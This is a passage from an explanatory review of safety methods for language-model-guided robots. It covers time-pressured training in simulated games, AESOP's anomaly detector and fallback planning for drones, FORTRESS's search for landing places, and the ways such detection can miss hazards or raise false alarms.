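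The study doesn't measure how much the new training method improves on prompting alone, because every model in the comparison had trained on the games. The closest substitute for a prompting-only model is AgileThinker, which the researchers built from a model trained on games that wait for it to act. On versions of the games left out of training, AgileThinker averaged 18% of the maximum reward across all time limits, compared with 83% for the new method. A simpler form of training, which capped the amount of reasoning before each action, reached 61%. Time pressure during training seems to matter a lot, and the new method adds another 22 percentage points.

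The methods also failed in different ways. The table shows results at 50 tokens per step for a version of Frogger left out of training. In this version, the frog had to cross the road and return.

| Training | Won | Lost through a bad action | Lost through acting too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| In games that wait | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| With a cap on reasoning | 24.2% | 75.8% | 0% |
| Full real-time training | 69.3% | 11.7% | 19.0% |

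This is further training, though the weights stay fixed when the unfamiliar version appears. The games are simple two-dimensional grids. Schneider and colleagues also point out that the gradual tightening requires control over how fast the world moves, which nobody has outside a simulator.

Acting late is fatal in Frogger because a frog that stands still in traffic gets hit. With a real machine, engineers can often make waiting safer, for example by having a drone slow down or hover.

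### AESOP: keeping several exits open

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents AESOP, which it applies to a delivery drone with backup landing sites. A fast detector checks every observation. If something looks unfamiliar, the drone follows a cautious path while a language model decides whether to continue or divert to one of the backup sites.

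The detector compares the scene with a store of descriptions from earlier, uneventful operation. As in DiLu's memory bank, a pretrained model turns each description into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, called an embedding. If e is the embedding of the current scene and e_i that of past scene i, the simplest anomaly score is

s(e) = −max over all i of (e · e_i) / (|e| |e_i|).

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and lower otherwise. The detector raises an alarm if s is above a threshold. With a threshold of −0.90, a scene whose best match has a similarity of 0.97 scores −0.97 and passes, while one whose best match has a similarity of 0.80 scores −0.80 and triggers the alarm.

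In most of their tests, Sinha and colleagues used the five best matches instead of one, and set the threshold so that 95% of past scenes would pass when compared with the rest. About one ordinary scene in twenty would therefore trigger a false alarm. At ten observations a second, that averages one false alarm every two seconds, although they would tend to cluster because successive scenes are similar.

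A form of model predictive control then keeps the backups within reach. At every step, it computes a plan for the normal task and one for each available fallback. All the plans must obey the drone's physical limits and known safety constraints. The fallback plans must also satisfy

x_i(T) ∈ R_i for every fallback i, and

u_i(k) = u_j(k) for all fallbacks i and j during the first K steps.

Here x_i is the drone's state under fallback plan i, u_i its commands, R_i its safe region, T the planning horizon and K the longest time allowed for the language model's answer. The first condition requires each plan to end in its safe region. The second makes all the fallback plans identical until the answer is due, so the drone can start before it knows which one it will need.

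Suppose a drone flies at 2.5 m/s and the model may take 1.5 seconds to respond. At that speed, the drone would travel 3.75 m while waiting. If the last point from which it can still reach a landing field is 3 m ahead, the controller has to slow or turn the drone so that it can still reach the field.

During normal flight, the task plan shares its first command with the fallback plans, so the next step never rules out every fallback. Sinha and colleagues proved that if the conditions can be met at the start, at least one fallback stays reachable throughout. After an alarm, the drone also takes at most T + 1 steps to reach whichever available fallback the language model chooses. The proof assumes that the controller's mathematical model of the drone is accurate, that the drone can stay in each safe region after reaching it, and that the language model never takes longer than K to choose.

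### Testing the detector and the drone

The fast detector can be more accurate than a much larger model. On written descriptions of air-taxi scenes, a detector using MPNet, an embedding model with 110 million weights, classified 93% correctly, compared with 86% for GPT-4 using step-by-step reasoning. The comparison favours the detector because it had a record of nearly all the ordinary objects in the test, while GPT-4 had to judge what was normal without one. But a real operator would have such a record, so the detector's advantage is still useful.

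Recognising which anomalies are dangerous takes more reasoning. On the same kind of scene, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning chose a fallback for 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones. GPT-3.5 did so for 82% of the dangerous anomalies and 28% of the harmless ones.

Sinha and colleagues then simulated 500 flights in which a dangerous anomaly appeared at a random moment. With AESOP, the drone always reached the landing region chosen by the language model. An earlier method that planned fallbacks but did not account for the model's delay succeeded in 23% of flights, and a controller that planned a fallback only after the model answered succeeded in 15%. The large gap shows the importance of planning for the delay. AESOP's 100% success rate is less surprising, because the simulation satisfied the assumptions of the proof. The rate also doesn't measure whether the model chose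 a wise place to land.

The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds for an answer. On the researchers' hardware, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning took 18.9 seconds on average and GPT-3.5 took 3.1, so the more accurate model was too slow for this drone. The researchers used GPT-3.5 in the physical trials and set K to 4.3 seconds, long enough for 95% of 500 timed queries. About one answer in twenty would therefore arrive late, although none did in the trials. The paper does not specify what the drone should do when an answer is late.

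In the trials, a real quadrotor had to land on a red box, with a blue box and a hovering zone as backups. When another drone occupied the red box, the quadrotor landed on the blue one, and when both were occupied, it moved to the hovering zone. An unfamiliar keyboard on the floor set off the alarm, but GPT-3.5 classified it as harmless and the quadrotor landed normally. Checking a camera image took about 0.05 seconds in total, fast enough for continuous monitoring. The trials show that the parts work together on a real machine, but they covered only a few prepared situations at speeds below 1 m/s, with a motion-capture system tracking the quadrotor's position.

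### FORTRESS: finding a landing place

People have to define AESOP's safe regions in advance, which is difficult for a drone flying over an unfamiliar city. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) introduces FORTRESS, which needs only a general description of safe places, such as "empty flat roofs". During normal flight, a vision-language model identifies suitable places in the camera image, and software converts them into three-dimensional positions. Another model lists general dangers, such as high temperatures or nearby people.

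On the researchers' drone, finding landing places took 5.8 seconds and listing dangers took 3.7 to 15.7 seconds, depending on the model. Because these steps are slow, FORTRESS stores their results for use in an emergency.

When a separate monitor raises the alarm, FORTRESS checks possible paths against the list. For each danger and each position x, it computes

cost(x) = Δ − [1 − cosine similarity],

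where the similarity is between the embeddings of the danger and of a description of the objects near x. The expression in brackets is a distance, so it is small when the two texts are close in meaning. FORTRESS sets Δ for each danger so that nearly all known safe descriptions are at least that far from it. A positive cost marks the position as unsafe.

Suppose Δ is 0.4 for the danger "worker injury". A ladder at a distance of 0.5 from that danger has a cost of −0.1 and is acceptable, while a person on a ladder, at a distance of 0.3, has a cost of 0.1 and is not. These numbers are made up, but Ganai and colleagues found this pattern when they tested FORTRESS on an ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in a room under construction. The system accepted a person and a ladder separately but flagged a person standing on a ladder, although its store of safe scenes contained no accidents.

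A planner then searches for a path on which no danger has a positive cost. It builds the path from short, randomly chosen segments and rejects any that enter an unsafe area or come too close to an obstacle. If it finds no safe path to one landing place, it tries the others in turn, then the next type of fallback.

### A fast check, but not always a better one

The table compares FORTRESS, using three different embedding models, with reasoning models asked directly whether each scene was safe. The scores are balanced accuracy, which averages the share of dangerous scenes flagged and the share of safe scenes accepted, so random guessing would score 0.50.

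| Method | Boat scenes | Car scenes | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS with Voyage AI | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| FORTRESS with Qwen2 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| FORTRESS with OpenAI | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| o3-mini asked directly | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| o4-mini asked directly | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

Ganai and colleagues conclude that FORTRESS is more accurate, and its best version does score highest in each of the three tests. But that version uses a different embedding model each time, and an engineer preparing for an unknown place wouldn't know which to choose. The best single choice, Voyage AI, averages 0.86 over the tests, hardly better than o3-mini's 0.84. In the robot test, FORTRESS with Qwen2 missed 18% of the dangerous scenes. o4-mini missed none, but it rejected 30% of the safe ones.

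FORTRESS has a much clearer advantage in speed. Its check took 0.011 seconds on the drone, while o3-mini took 3.2 seconds to answer. Path planning was slower than the check, at 1.28 seconds on average, and a car at 15 m/s would travel 19 m in that time.

In a simulated city, FORTRESS found a safe path to a roof in more than 90% of cases. One comparison method, adapted from AESOP, avoided collisions but ignored other dangers, so some of its paths led close to a fire engine or a rooftop party. Another, adapted from Safe-Lang, stayed 4 m away from every detected object, harmful or not, and often found no path at all. The comparison supports using danger descriptions in planning, but it doesn't test AESOP's main strength, which is keeping fallbacks reachable while a model computes its response.

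The researchers also tested FORTRESS on a real drone flying over a model city. The drone landed on a roof garden and avoided roofs with a fire, construction work and parked vehicles. As in the AESOP trials, motion capture supplied the drone's position. In the tests with the four-legged robot, FORTRESS only classified scenes and didn't plan the robot's escape.

Later work applies recovery planning to other controllers. *ReSwitch* chooses when a drone should give up a chase, and *ForkCast* (2026) uses predictions of alternative futures to help vision-language-action models recover.

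### Hazards that get through

A fallback helps only if something triggers it. AESOP's detector flags scenes that differ from past experience, so it may miss a danger whose description resembles something ordinary. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a swarm of birds, which is close in meaning to the single bird that a drone routinely meets. The detectors that Hodge and colleagues reviewed generally share this weakness because they measure unfamiliarity rather than danger.

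Errors at each stage also add up. In a simulated driving test, AESOP's best text-based detector caught 95% of the hazards. If GPT-4 then recognised 89% of those as dangerous, as it did in the air-taxi test, and the errors were independent, only

0.95 × 0.89 ≈ 85%

of the hazards would lead to a fallback. The two figures come from different tests, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why two good components can still make an unreliable safeguard.

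The 95% also depends on a correct list of the objects in view. When the list came from a real object detector, the best text-based version classified only about 70% of scenes correctly, partly because the detector had trouble with simulated images. Errors in position are just as serious. FORTRESS kept the simulated drone 4 m away from dangerous objects, but if it placed a fire 5 m from its true position, that margin would protect the wrong area. SAGE-LLM's filter has the same weakness because it relies on the exact position and size of every obstacle.

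False alarms become more common in new places, where a reliable detector would be most useful. When Sinha and colleagues removed the routes containing hazards from the store of past scenes, false alarms rose from 5% to 19% with text descriptions and from 5% to 57% with a detector that compared images directly. Slowing down for each false alarm may be acceptable for a drone but dangerous for a car on a motorway. Needless interventions also hurt the AESOP adaptation in the AutoAgent0 study.

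Some hazards change how the machine itself behaves. Ice, for example, multiplies a car's braking distance. If AESOP's controller still used a dry-road model, it would treat an unreachable fallback as reachable, and the proof would no longer apply. Ganai and colleagues also leave slippery surfaces and wind to future work.

Sometimes no fallback is safe. AESOP's language model can choose only from the regions supplied to it. The proof guarantees that the drone can reach at least one of them, but it doesn't guarantee that the region is free of smoke or people. FORTRESS can reject a region with those hazards, but in the simulated city it found no plan when every roof had something dangerous on it. It can record which dangers ruled out each option, which would help engineers after the flight. But the drone would still need somewhere to go, so a person would need to give it another kind of fallback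 before take-off.
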